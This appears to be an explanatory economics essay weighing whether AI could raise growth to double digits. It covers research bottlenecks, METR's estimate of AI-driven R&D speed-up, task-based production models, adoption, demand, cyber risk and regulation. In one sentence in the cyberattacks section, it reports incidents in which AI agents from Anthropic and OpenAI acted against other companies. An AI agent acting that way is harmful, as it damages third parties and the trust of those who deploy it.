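Research consists of many tasks, and AI may be good at only some of them. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much the remaining tasks hold back progress. He assumes that the output of research is a kind of harmonic mean of its tasks, an average that the weakest tasks dominate. Similarly, flying very fast for part of a long journey saves little time if the rest is on foot.

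About a third of research spending now goes to machines, materials and buildings, and the rest goes to people. If those machines, materials and buildings became infinitely productive, research would take a third less time, making it 1.5 times as fast. Laboratories could also put the money they saved toward the remaining tasks, which would speed up research by another factor of 1.5, to 2.25 times its current pace. The table shows this and other results, assuming that machines now do half of all research tasks.

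| Change in research | Speed of progress (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| AI becomes infinitely productive at half of what machines and materials now do | 1.44 |
| Machines become infinitely productive at everything they now do | 2.25 |
| They also take over 25% of researchers' tasks | 4 |
| They also take over 90% of researchers' tasks | 225 |

How many tasks machines can do therefore matters more than how well they do them. Output growth of 10, 30 and 100 percent would require TFP to grow 4, 13 and 34 times as fast as it does now. By Jones's formula, even infinitely productive machines would have to take over at least 25, 58 and 74 percent of researchers' tasks, respectively, to achieve this. These speedups are only initial and assume today's research budgets. If ideas keep getting harder to find, progress will slow again unless budgets or automation keep increasing.

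Jones gives the example of regression analysis, a standard statistical method in economics. A computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet our understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly as fast. Jones also cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found that a harmonic mean fits the typical field. That study measured how much a weak member holds back a human team, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. An AI system might also avoid a slow step, for example by replacing an experiment with a simulation.

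The bottlenecks vary by field. Thinking and computing make up nearly all the work in pure mathematics and software design, so AI could speed up these fields enormously. Drug development and particle physics depend on experiments, so even much better reasoning might speed them up only modestly. AI research also involves experiments, which need chips. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that interviewed researchers raised computing as a limit most often, in 11 interviews, while they mentioned a shortage of good data in 5.

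A shortage of data could limit technological progress in general. Trammell and Korinek point out that much useful knowledge comes from making and using things, and that AI developers have so far relied on a huge stock of text already on the internet. Further progress may require records of what people learn at work. If so, the supply of data would grow with the economy rather than with the number of AI researchers, and better software alone could not produce explosive growth.

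Companies might also lose their reason to invest in research. An inventor profits from a cheaper process only until someone invents a cheaper one, which economists call creative destruction. If automated research made every invention obsolete within weeks, many inventions would never repay their cost. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which automating one of the two stages of innovation slows growth, because faster progress at that stage shortens the time during which work at the other stage earns profits. This seems a weaker objection than the need for experiments, because automation also makes research cheaper. An invention that costs a tenth as much needs only a tenth of the profits to repay its cost. Governments can also fund research that companies will not.

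### How much AI is speeding up research now

The best evidence on AI research comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

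The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

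Doubling the speed of research is a large effect, but it does not show whether progress will keep accelerating. Jones's formula predicts about the same speed-up if machines become extremely good at their present tasks and people keep doing the rest. Under Jones's assumptions, progress would then level off near this speed unless AI took over more of the researchers' work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR had so far seen no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop a further speed-up.

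AI is becoming able to do more of that work. Trammell and Korinek cite METR research finding that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. More recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from METR's tests of public models that abilities useful for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

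Choosing which experiments to run may be harder to automate than carrying them out. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* often expected this, and one of them argued that most research ideas are mediocre while a few matter a great deal. If AI became better than people at choosing experiments, this would partly make up for scarce chips, because the same number of experiments would yield more knowledge.

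All of this evidence is about AI progress rather than TFP growth across the economy. Growth accounting weights an industry's productivity gains by its sales relative to GDP. US spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2 percent of GDP, so even if productivity in making it doubled every year, that would directly add at most about 1.4 points to annual TFP growth. To raise TFP growth to 5 percent a year, let alone 15 or 41, AI would have to speed up research in medicine, energy, construction and many other fields. Jones warns that any fields where progress stayed slow would hold back the whole economy. Even if technology in every field began improving twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic's models, TFP growth would rise only from about 1.25 to 2.5 percent a year, half of what 10 percent output growth requires.

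## Essential tasks that machines do not perform

Faster research will add little to output if the economy still depends on work that only people can do. A hospital with perfect diagnostic software still needs nurses, and a house with perfect plans still needs electricians to wire it. Many economists expect such work to keep growth far below 10 percent a year even if AI becomes extremely capable.

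### Production as a set of tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a production function that divides the economy's work into tasks:

Y = (Σ α_i × Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Y_i is the amount of task i, and α_i is the importance of that task. σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, so the tasks are gross complements. If σ is 0.5 and there are two equally important tasks, doing a thousand times as much of only one would not quite double total output.

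In Jones and Tonetti's model, the number of tasks never changes, and each invention is a new way to do an old task. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms automate the task once machines can do it more cheaply.

A task that limits total output in this way is a weak link. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that the idea draws heavily on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because its rubber O-ring seals turned brittle in the cold. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing some of its dangers sooner. Large gains require machines to take over nearly every link,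 but a criminal using AI to disable the financial system would need to break only one.

### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-rising productivity often shrink as a share of the economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones give farming and manufacturing as examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Machines made food and goods cheap, and people did not buy enough extra to offset the lower prices. Spending moved to services that improve slowly, and these became relatively expensive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

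A shift in spending toward industries with slow productivity growth slows GDP growth because each industry's contribution depends on its share of spending. Suppose two industries each receive half of all spending, productivity grows by 10 percent a year in one and 1 percent in the other, and the elasticity of substitution between their products is 0.5. Output grows by 5.5 percent a year at first. After 27 years, the price of the fast industry's products has fallen by 90 percent relative to the other's, but the fast industry's share of spending has fallen to 24 percent and output grows by only 3.2 percent a year. Growth eventually approaches 1 percent, the rate of the slow industry.

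Automation works against this by moving tasks from the slow group to the fast one. Aghion and colleagues show that the two forces can balance. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, growth can stay steady and workers can keep about two thirds of all income, even as they do fewer tasks. This could explain why 150 years of automation have not sped up US growth.

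### What unlimited productivity would be worth

Suppose AI makes some tasks infinitely productive, and these tasks now account for a share s of GDP. In the production function, each group of tasks makes up the same fraction of the sum as it does of spending. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative when σ is below 1, so the automated tasks' part of the sum falls to zero as their output becomes infinite. What remains is 1 − s of the old sum. Raising this to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the gain in output:

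new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between software and other inputs (σ) is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent.

Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, which they assume accounts for half of labour income, or a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, infinite productivity in this work would raise output by 19 percent (the paper gives 18). The gain would be 50 percent with σ at 0.5 and 238 percent with σ at 0.75. These are one-time increases in the level of output. Spread over ten years, they would add about 1.8, 4.1 and 13 percentage points to annual growth.

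The formula probably understates the gain, because it includes no further output from workers whom AI replaces. If all of them moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be 48 percent instead of 19. If machines and buildings could also move freely to other uses, it would be 78 percent. Accountants would need time to retrain as electricians, but many people can change jobs over a decade.

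The table shows how much of the economy would have to become infinitely productive to raise growth from 3 percent to each of the three rates for ten years.

| Growth per year | σ = 0.3, nothing moves | σ = 0.3, everything moves | σ = 0.5, nothing moves | σ = 0.5, everything moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 37% | 48% | 28% |
| 30% | 99.6% | 80% | 90% | 69% |
| 100% | over 99.9999% | 99% | 99.9% | 96% |

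The economy could therefore grow 10 percent a year for a decade while people still did a large part of its work, but it could not grow 100 percent a year for a decade under the same condition.

### Evidence on the elasticity

Economists have few direct estimates of σ, but many estimates of how easily firms replace labour with capital. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that puts the average of these at 0.3, and newer studies that find 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that σ must be lower than these figures because the estimates partly reflect firms automating new tasks, whereas σ describes an economy in which the set of automated tasks stays fixed.

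But *capital* in these studies includes buildings and trucks as well as computers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that such broad estimates may reveal little about how AI replaces labour, because the same technology can replace workers in one firm and help them in another, depending on how each organises its work. The estimates also come from periods of fairly slow change. Firms with decades to redesign their products around very cheap machine work might find more ways to avoid expensive human tasks.

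Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have risen sharply. According to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent.

This is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it doesn't show how far below. Suppose that computing per unit of output grew a hundredfold while its income share fell by 30 percent. An elasticity slightly above 0.9 would explain this even if computers took over no new tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, the share would have fallen almost to zero unless computers had taken over many new tasks. Computers did take over new tasks, so σ is probably well below 0.9, but the income share alone isn't enough to separate the effect of σ from the effect of new tasks.

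### How much past growth came from automation

To separate them, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. No official statistics record this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each industry, it listed 100 or more essential tasks, such as assembling engines or fitting windshields in the car industry, and estimated how much of each task was automated in different years. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7 percent of the tasks still done by people each year.

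Jones and Tonetti combined these figures with official data on output and income, and concluded that machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If machines had kept improving but taken on no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of later TFP growth would not have happened, because their existing tasks would have become so cheap that further improvements hardly mattered.

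These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. When asked about car plants of 1957, ChatGPT has to rely on whatever records survive, and nobody has yet checked its answers against a large set of historical sources.

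### If history continues, and if every machine improves like a computer

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future using a model in which automation speeds up research as well as production, and the new ideas lead to more automation. The outcome depends on how fast machines improve.

If machines keep improving at their past rate, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. By 2060, incomes are 13 percent higher than they would have been with steady growth (19 percent in the January version).

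The other simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where their advantage over people has grown by 9.5 points a year. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones presents revised runs of both simulations in slides from May 2026, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. In these runs, growth in the faster simulation reaches about 13 percent by 2040, and the slower simulation barely changes.

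The computer case is more a thought experiment than a forecast. Its growth rate starts at 4.2 percent, about twice the normal US rate, so the economy is not yet on that path. But the case shows that an economy with weak links can still grow by 10 percent a year.

For each speed of improvement, Jones and Tonetti consider three possible endings:

- Machines eventually do everything. Growth then explodes, and all income goes to the owners of capital. At the historical pace this takes about two centuries, according to Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a seminar on the paper.
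- People always do 3 percent of tasks. Growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5 percent a year.
- The share of human tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Capital's share of income settles at about 36 percent. At the historical pace of improvement, growth very slowly approaches 19 percent a year.

At the historical pace, the three paths look almost identical for 75 years. People now do about 19 percent of tasks, so whether machines can ever do the last 3 percent makes no difference until they have taken over the other 16. That would take more than a century if machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, or somewhat less if automation sped up. Whether some work will always need people therefore has little effect on growth before 2050, which depends instead on how quickly machines take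 over tasks that are difficult but possible to automate.

The 19 percent figure is sensitive to its assumptions. One is that population grows by 1 percent a year forever, and halving that rate would halve long-run growth. Small changes in the feedback between ideas and automation could also lower the figure to 9 percent or make growth explosive.

### Whether automation could be much faster

The most important objections concern this pace. If machines in the same model took over all but 5 percent of tasks and became unlimited in number, and displaced workers could do the remaining tasks as well as anyone else, output per person would be about eight and a half times today's level. Spread over 75 years, that gain would add 2.9 percentage points to annual growth. It would add 11 points over 20 years and 24 points over ten. Even with an elasticity of 0.3, then, weak links prevent fast growth only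 if automation is slow.

Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* gives several reasons why growth might speed up. In Jones and Tonetti's model, one general stock of ideas improves machines at every task, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. Their incentive to do so would grow because the tasks that machines cannot do take up a rising share of spending (Baumol's cost disease), so a company would earn more by automating one. The model also does not distinguish AI research from other research, so it cannot represent AI systems that improve themselves. Coey adds that AI may help scientists build on earlier work and choose better questions, which would change parameters that Jones and Tonetti took from earlier studies of research.

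He also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate input. This would change less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already fully replace people at any task the machines can do. The open question is how soon digital workers could take over new tasks. He adds that people and AI often do a task together, so better AI would make people more productive at the bottlenecks themselves, perhaps by much more than 0.5 percent a year.

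The blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably continue for several decades to do work such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and looking after a patient with dementia. The blog predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. It argues that AI systems began to learn general skills about a decade ago, too recently to show up in data that end between 2017 and 2023.

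Most of its evidence is about software, however, and it assumes the trend extends to physical work. Robots can now sort brackets on a car production line, but that is much easier than rewiring an old house. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known robot race in 2005. He also recalls the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

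Economic theory does not settle how fast automation will be. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a model in which machines' productivity at the next task to be automated keeps pace with their productivity at tasks already automated. Automation is then fast enough to overcome Baumol's cost disease, even though tasks are gross complements. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with the model by Davidson and colleagues, in which fast enough automation also overcomes bottlenecks.

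### Whether there would be enough machines

Fast automation also needs a large number of machines. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find a simple condition for when human work holds back output. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, L the number of workers, and K the number of machines, counted by how many workers they could replace. Human tasks are the bottleneck only if

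K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

If machines can do 90 percent of tasks, the right-hand side is 9. With fewer than nine machines per worker, there are too few machines to do all the work they can do, so people do some of it too. Each new machine then frees a person for the tasks that only people can do, and output rises in proportion to K + L. The condition does not depend on σ, so however poorly tasks substitute for each other, the tasks that only people can do don't limit output until there are nine machines per worker.

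Suppose machines can do 90 percent of tasks in an economy that starts with one machine per worker. Output could grow fivefold before human work became the bottleneck. That would take 17 years at 10 percent annual growth, six years at 30 percent and a little over two at 100 percent. After that, adding machines would help less and less. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.3, output could never exceed about 13 times its starting level unless machines became able to do more tasks.

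The same human tasks might therefore allow many years of 10 percent growth but stop 100 percent growth almost at once. Korinek and Suh also show that automation raises output less when there are fewer machines. Going from no automation to full automation doubles output in an economy with one machine per worker and multiplies it by eleven in an economy with ten machines per worker.

This is a problem for the prediction of 30 percent growth by 2040. Even if robots could do any job by 2030, there would be far fewer robots than workers, based on Denain and Rivière's estimate of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by then. The number of robots would have to double every year for most of the following decade.

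### Human work that growth can do without

Some human work might never hold back growth, even if machines never do it. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand or become ever more valuable as the economy grows, from supplementary work, which can stay the same size without an unlimited rise in its price. Producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. Restrepo suggests that hospitality, live performance and crafts may be supplementary, because people would miss them but the economy could grow without more of them.

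Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do any work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He proves that the economy then automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Output eventually grows as fast as computing power, or faster if AI also does research. If AI does research with the return of 1/3 used earlier, computing power would have to grow by about 7 percent a year to sustain 10 percent output growth, 22 percent to sustain 30 percent, and 68 percent to sustain 100 percent.

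The capacity of AI chips now grows by about 130 percent a year, but this overstates the growth of what Restrepo calls "computing power", which includes the energy and machinery needed for physical work. Those expand much more slowly. He also assumes a growth rate for computing power rather than deriving it from the model, so his result does not show that the economy could sustain any of these rates.

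Restrepo doubts that patients would keep preferring human doctors to equally good machines. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a team of superhuman AI doctors because it lacked a human touch. His argument is persuasive when people mainly want a result, such as a cure, but much weaker when they specifically want a human, as with a priest, a footballer or a friend. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society chooses to keep for people "nostalgic jobs" and include judges among their examples. Enough of these jobs could keep wages rising, though output would be somewhat lower.

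Whether such services would slow growth depends on how people spend their money as everything else gets cheaper. Suppose human services start at 10 percent of spending and their output never grows, while machines produce everything else. The table shows the results after ten years for elasticities of substitution of 0.5 and 2 between human services and other goods. Growth is weighted by current spending, roughly as in official GDP statistics.

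| Growth of machine-made output | Human share of spending (elasticity 0.5) | Total growth (elasticity 0.5) | Human share of spending (elasticity 2) | Total growth (elasticity 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 8% | 6% | 9% |
| 30% | 61% | 11% | 3% | 29% |
| 100% | 99% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 99% |

If machine-made goods are poor substitutes for services that people provide in person, people spend most of their growing incomes on those services, which stay scarce. In that case, even if machine-made output grows 100 percent a year, total growth almost stops within a decade. If people are happy to replace a live concert with a better video game, in-person services become a tiny part of the economy and hardly affect its growth.

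Workers who lost other jobs could also move into these human services. If five times as many people provided them by the end of the decade, total growth in the 30 percent case would be about 27 percent instead of 11, even with an elasticity of 0.5. But if the services employed a tenth of the workforce at the start, they would employ half of it by then, so the expansion could not continue for long.

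## Adoption, demand and regulation

Most growth models assume that firms automate a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply, and that someone buys whatever the machines produce. But firms often wait years before using a new technology, and may then use it for only a small part of their work. Even heavy use adds little to output if it saves little time or if customers cannot pay for more. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, expects AI models to keep improving very fast but to spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*).

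### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas expect an explosion in what AI can do, but suggest 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline for growth in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They argue that double-digit growth in that time would require five things:

1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
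3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. No AI-driven cyberattacks destroy economic value.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

In their view, all five conditions must hold. Each covers a different step between what AI can do and what a country produces, so success at one step may not make up for failure at another. For example, factories that could triple their production will not do so without orders.

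Listing conditions like this can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each of the five conditions had a 70 percent chance of being met and all were independent, the chance of meeting all five would be 17 percent. But AI that could automate research would probably also be better at helping firms adopt it and at defending computers, so meeting one condition would tend to make the others more likely.

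The list of conditions is also stricter than 10 percent growth requires. On Binder's estimates, a fully automated economy could grow that fast by copying existing machines, without explosive improvement in technology. Growth of 100 percent leaves much less room for any condition to fail.

The second condition could fail if spending shifts towards human services, and the fifth could fail if experiments are slow. The other three depend on how firms, customers and attackers behave.

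### How long electricity and computers took

Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1919, and productivity growth in manufacturing sped up only in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David traced much of the delay to the design of factories. Owners first used one large electric motor to turn the same shafts and belts as the steam engine had. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work, which they often did only when the old plant had worn out.

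Computers were also slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about four decades after large companies began buying computers.

Neither technology lifted US growth above its usual 2 percent for long. A post on the blog survival8 (2026) argues that each new technology arrived as the gains from the last one were running out, so it kept growth from falling. In the post's pessimistic case, AI does the same for another fifty years.

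The table shows how much the speed of adoption affects growth. It assumes that fully adopted AI would make output either three or ten times as large, that adoption follows an S-shaped curve, and that growth would otherwise be 3 percent.

| Time for adoption to rise from 10 to 90 percent | Growth in the fastest year if AI triples output | Growth in the fastest year if AI raises output tenfold |
|---|---|---|
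| 5 years | 31% | 69% |
| 10 years | 16% | 33% |
| 20 years | 9% | 17% |
| 30 years | 7% | 12% |

If AI spread as slowly as electric motors, which took about three decades, annual growth would never reach 10 percent, even if AI eventually tripled output. A tenfold gain in output would have to spread in less than four years for growth to reach 100 percent in a single year.

### How much firms use AI now

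The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. In September 2023, 3.7 percent said they had used it to produce goods or services, rising to about 10 percent by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question to cover any business function. On the new measure, use rose from 17.3 percent that month to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace, about eight percentage points a year, it would take another eight years for 90 percent of businesses to use AI at all.

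Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees in the same survey use it, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49.

Other sources give higher figures because they cover different firms and define use differently. Ramp, a company that tracks businesses' card and invoice payments, found that 56.1 percent of those businesses were paying for AI in August 2026, up only 0.4 points from the month before. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69 percent of firms used AI.

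These figures count a firm that uses AI once a week the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but their use averaged 1.5 hours a week. That is less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week, so even if AI doubled their output in those hours, their total output would rise by only about 4 percent. By comparison, Epoch AI's simulations reach 30 percent growth only when AI does roughly 50 to 70 percent of all useful tasks.

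Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. In the Census survey of late 2025 and early 2026, 95.7 percent of firms said AI had not changed their number of employees. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and that it has had little effect on national productivity, though they expect large and lasting effects eventually.

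The executives' forecasts are weak evidence about the 2030s, because they mostly reflect experience with AI systems that developers have since greatly improved. The survey results are better evidence that in early 2026 firms were not close to automating most of their work. Ramp economist Ara Kharazian told Nolan that, apart from coding agents, AI companies still had no product that meaningfully raised the productivity of most office workers.

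### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

An AI system can help a company adopt it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. The system can write the software that connects it to the company's records, test the result and teach employees to use it. If firms adopt AI slowly mainly because such work is expensive, better AI should shorten the delay. Using AI for office work also requires no new buildings, and AI prices are falling. Nolan reports that the average price of a million tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, fell from about $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in the latest Ramp data.

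New companies could build their operations around AI and take customers from slower rivals. Yotzov and colleagues found that AI use was higher at younger and more productive firms, which is consistent with this. But new firms need time to grow, and in industries such as health care and electricity they also need licences, equipment and customers' trust.

AI is less able to help with the decisions that adoption requires. Managers must decide who is responsible for mistakes and whose job will change, and the people who have to carry out the change may be the ones who lose from it. Conversable Economist suggests that organisational and political change could be the weak link. The Census figures show little sign so far that AI is removing these obstacles, since use has risen steadily while AI models have improved much faster.

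Epoch AI considers very slow automation one of the strongest arguments against explosive growth. But it estimates that developers could cross even the largest plausible gap between AI's first economic effects and full automation in less than forty years, as computing becomes cheaper and more efficient. By the arithmetic in the table, growth would peak at just under 10 percent if a tenfold gain took forty years to spread. Slow automation could therefore rule out 30 percent growth but leave 10 percent possible.

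### Who would buy the output

Automation could reduce demand for the goods it produces, because workers are also customers. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only 10 of each a day. If machines take over the fishing and coconut gathering, the workers earn nothing and can't buy food. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but most of them stand idle because the owners want only 200 units in total.

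Imas turns the story into a model in which firms produce only what people want to buy:

output = baseline spending / (1 − share of extra income that people spend)

Suppose workers spend 90 percent of any extra income and owners spend 20 percent. If workers receive 60 percent of all income, people on average spend 62 percent of extra income. With baseline spending of 38, which doesn't depend on income, output is 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100. Now suppose AI cuts workers' share of income to 5 percent, so people on average spend only 23.5 percent of extra income. AI also lowers prices by 30 percent, but this raises baseline spending only to 40 because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

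The fall depends on how little people want to buy at the lower prices. If baseline spending doubled instead, output would stay at about 100. Imas uses artificial light as an example of limited wants. Its price fell 40,000-fold between 1800 and the 1990s, and nobody now wants 40,000 times as much light. But a reader of the essay replied that light use per person had risen about 13,000-fold. If that is right, spending on light per person fell by only about two thirds, and cheaper light greatly increased demand.

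The basic model also leaves out investment. Owners who do not want more fish can pay for more machines, and spending on machines and factories adds to demand. When Imas adds investment, keeping output at 100 requires investing more than half of it. Imas considers this unrealistic without many more profitable projects, and output in the example drops to about 37. Lower interest rates would normally encourage firms to borrow the extra savings, but rates cannot fall far below zero because people can hold cash instead.

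Explosive growth requires investment on that scale. In Binder's model, a fully automated economy grows by 52 percent a year when it reinvests half its output. The saving that causes a slump in Imas's model could therefore fund explosive growth, if investors found enough worth building. Even 10 percent growth at today's saving rate requires machines that repay their cost in about 22 months. Firms that expected such returns would borrow at interest rates far above zero.

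Those returns still depend on someone buying what the machines make. Firms can sell machines to other machine makers for some years, but investors will eventually stop paying for factories if they expect no demand for the final products. Imas thinks wealthy owners would probably find new things to want, such as life extension or virtual worlds. So far, investors have not waited for proof of demand. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts investment by the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025 and about twice that in 2026. The 2026 figure is still only about 2 percent of total world investment.

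A shortage of buyers is more likely to cause a slump than to limit growth permanently. If people want to buy more but lack the money, a government can give it to them. Imas favours a fund that owns a share of the country's capital and pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska does with its oil revenue. Such policies wouldn't help if everyone already had all they wanted, but the world today is very far from that point.

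A slump could still make a prediction about the next 10 to 15 years wrong. US output fell by more than a quarter after 1929 and took about seven years to recover. If an economy didn't grow for five years and then grew by 10 percent a year for ten, its average growth over the 15 years would be only 6.6 percent a year.

Edhan and Hellman warn that automation might also leave an economy with too little saving. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save out of their wages for retirement. As software lasts longer, companies need fewer programmers, wages fall, and the young save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below where it began, with 65 percent less capital. A higher saving rate prevents the decline. In a different model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, growth is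 11.7 or 2.2 percent a year depending on how saving responds to automation, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026).

Taxes and public funds can correct either a slump or a shortage of capital, but the remedies differ. Giving money to people who will spend it helps in a slump, while a shortage of capital requires more saving. Spreading the ownership of capital widely could help with both.

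### Cyberattacks and trust

AI makes it easier to find security flaws. *Who Pays?*, from the US research institute CSIS, reports that large technology companies using Anthropic's Mythos model found previously unknown flaws five to ten times as fast as before, and more than 10,000 of them within a month of the model's release. Companies can repair the flaws they find, but attackers can use similar models and need only one unrepaired flaw.

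The direct cost of cybersecurity would have to be enormous to stop double-digit growth. Marginal Revolution's *How much will cybersecurity costs rise?* (2026) cites an estimate of $100 billion a year in extra costs worldwide, a 20 percent increase that equals less than 0.1 percent of world output. A steady annual loss, even a large one, lowers the level of output but not its growth rate. To reduce growth from 10 to 3 percent, the losses would have to increase every year by more than 6 percent of output.

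An attack that shut down a payment system or power grid could cost far more than this estimate. Attacks could also reduce growth by making people afraid to use AI. Nolan suggests that incidents in which AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI acted against other companies have already damaged trust and might slow adoption. Double-digit growth requires firms to give AI systems control of most of their work, so a loss of trust could reduce growth more than the direct damage from an attack.

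### Whether regulation could hold growth down

Serious incidents would also make strict regulation more likely. Erdil and Besiroglu describe several forms it could take. Governments could enforce limits on the largest training runs for some time, because training the most advanced AI systems requires large data centres, which governments can find and inspect. Judges could interpret copyright law in a way that denied developers much of their training data. Governments could also require human supervision in places such as courtrooms and hospitals, which would keep some tasks for people after machines could do them.

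Rules on construction might matter as much as rules on AI. Factories, mines and power lines need permits, and factories already take much longer to build in most Western countries than in China.

Legal limits on automation affect output in the same way as technical ones. Suppose that laws, or safety problems that required human oversight, reserved a quarter of all tasks for people. Epoch AI suggests that this could prevent explosive growth if other tasks were poor substitutes for the reserved ones. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, unlimited machines would raise output about sevenfold if displaced workers and equipment moved to the reserved tasks. That would allow 20 years of growth at 10 percent a year, but less than eight years at 30 percent and less than three at 100 percent.

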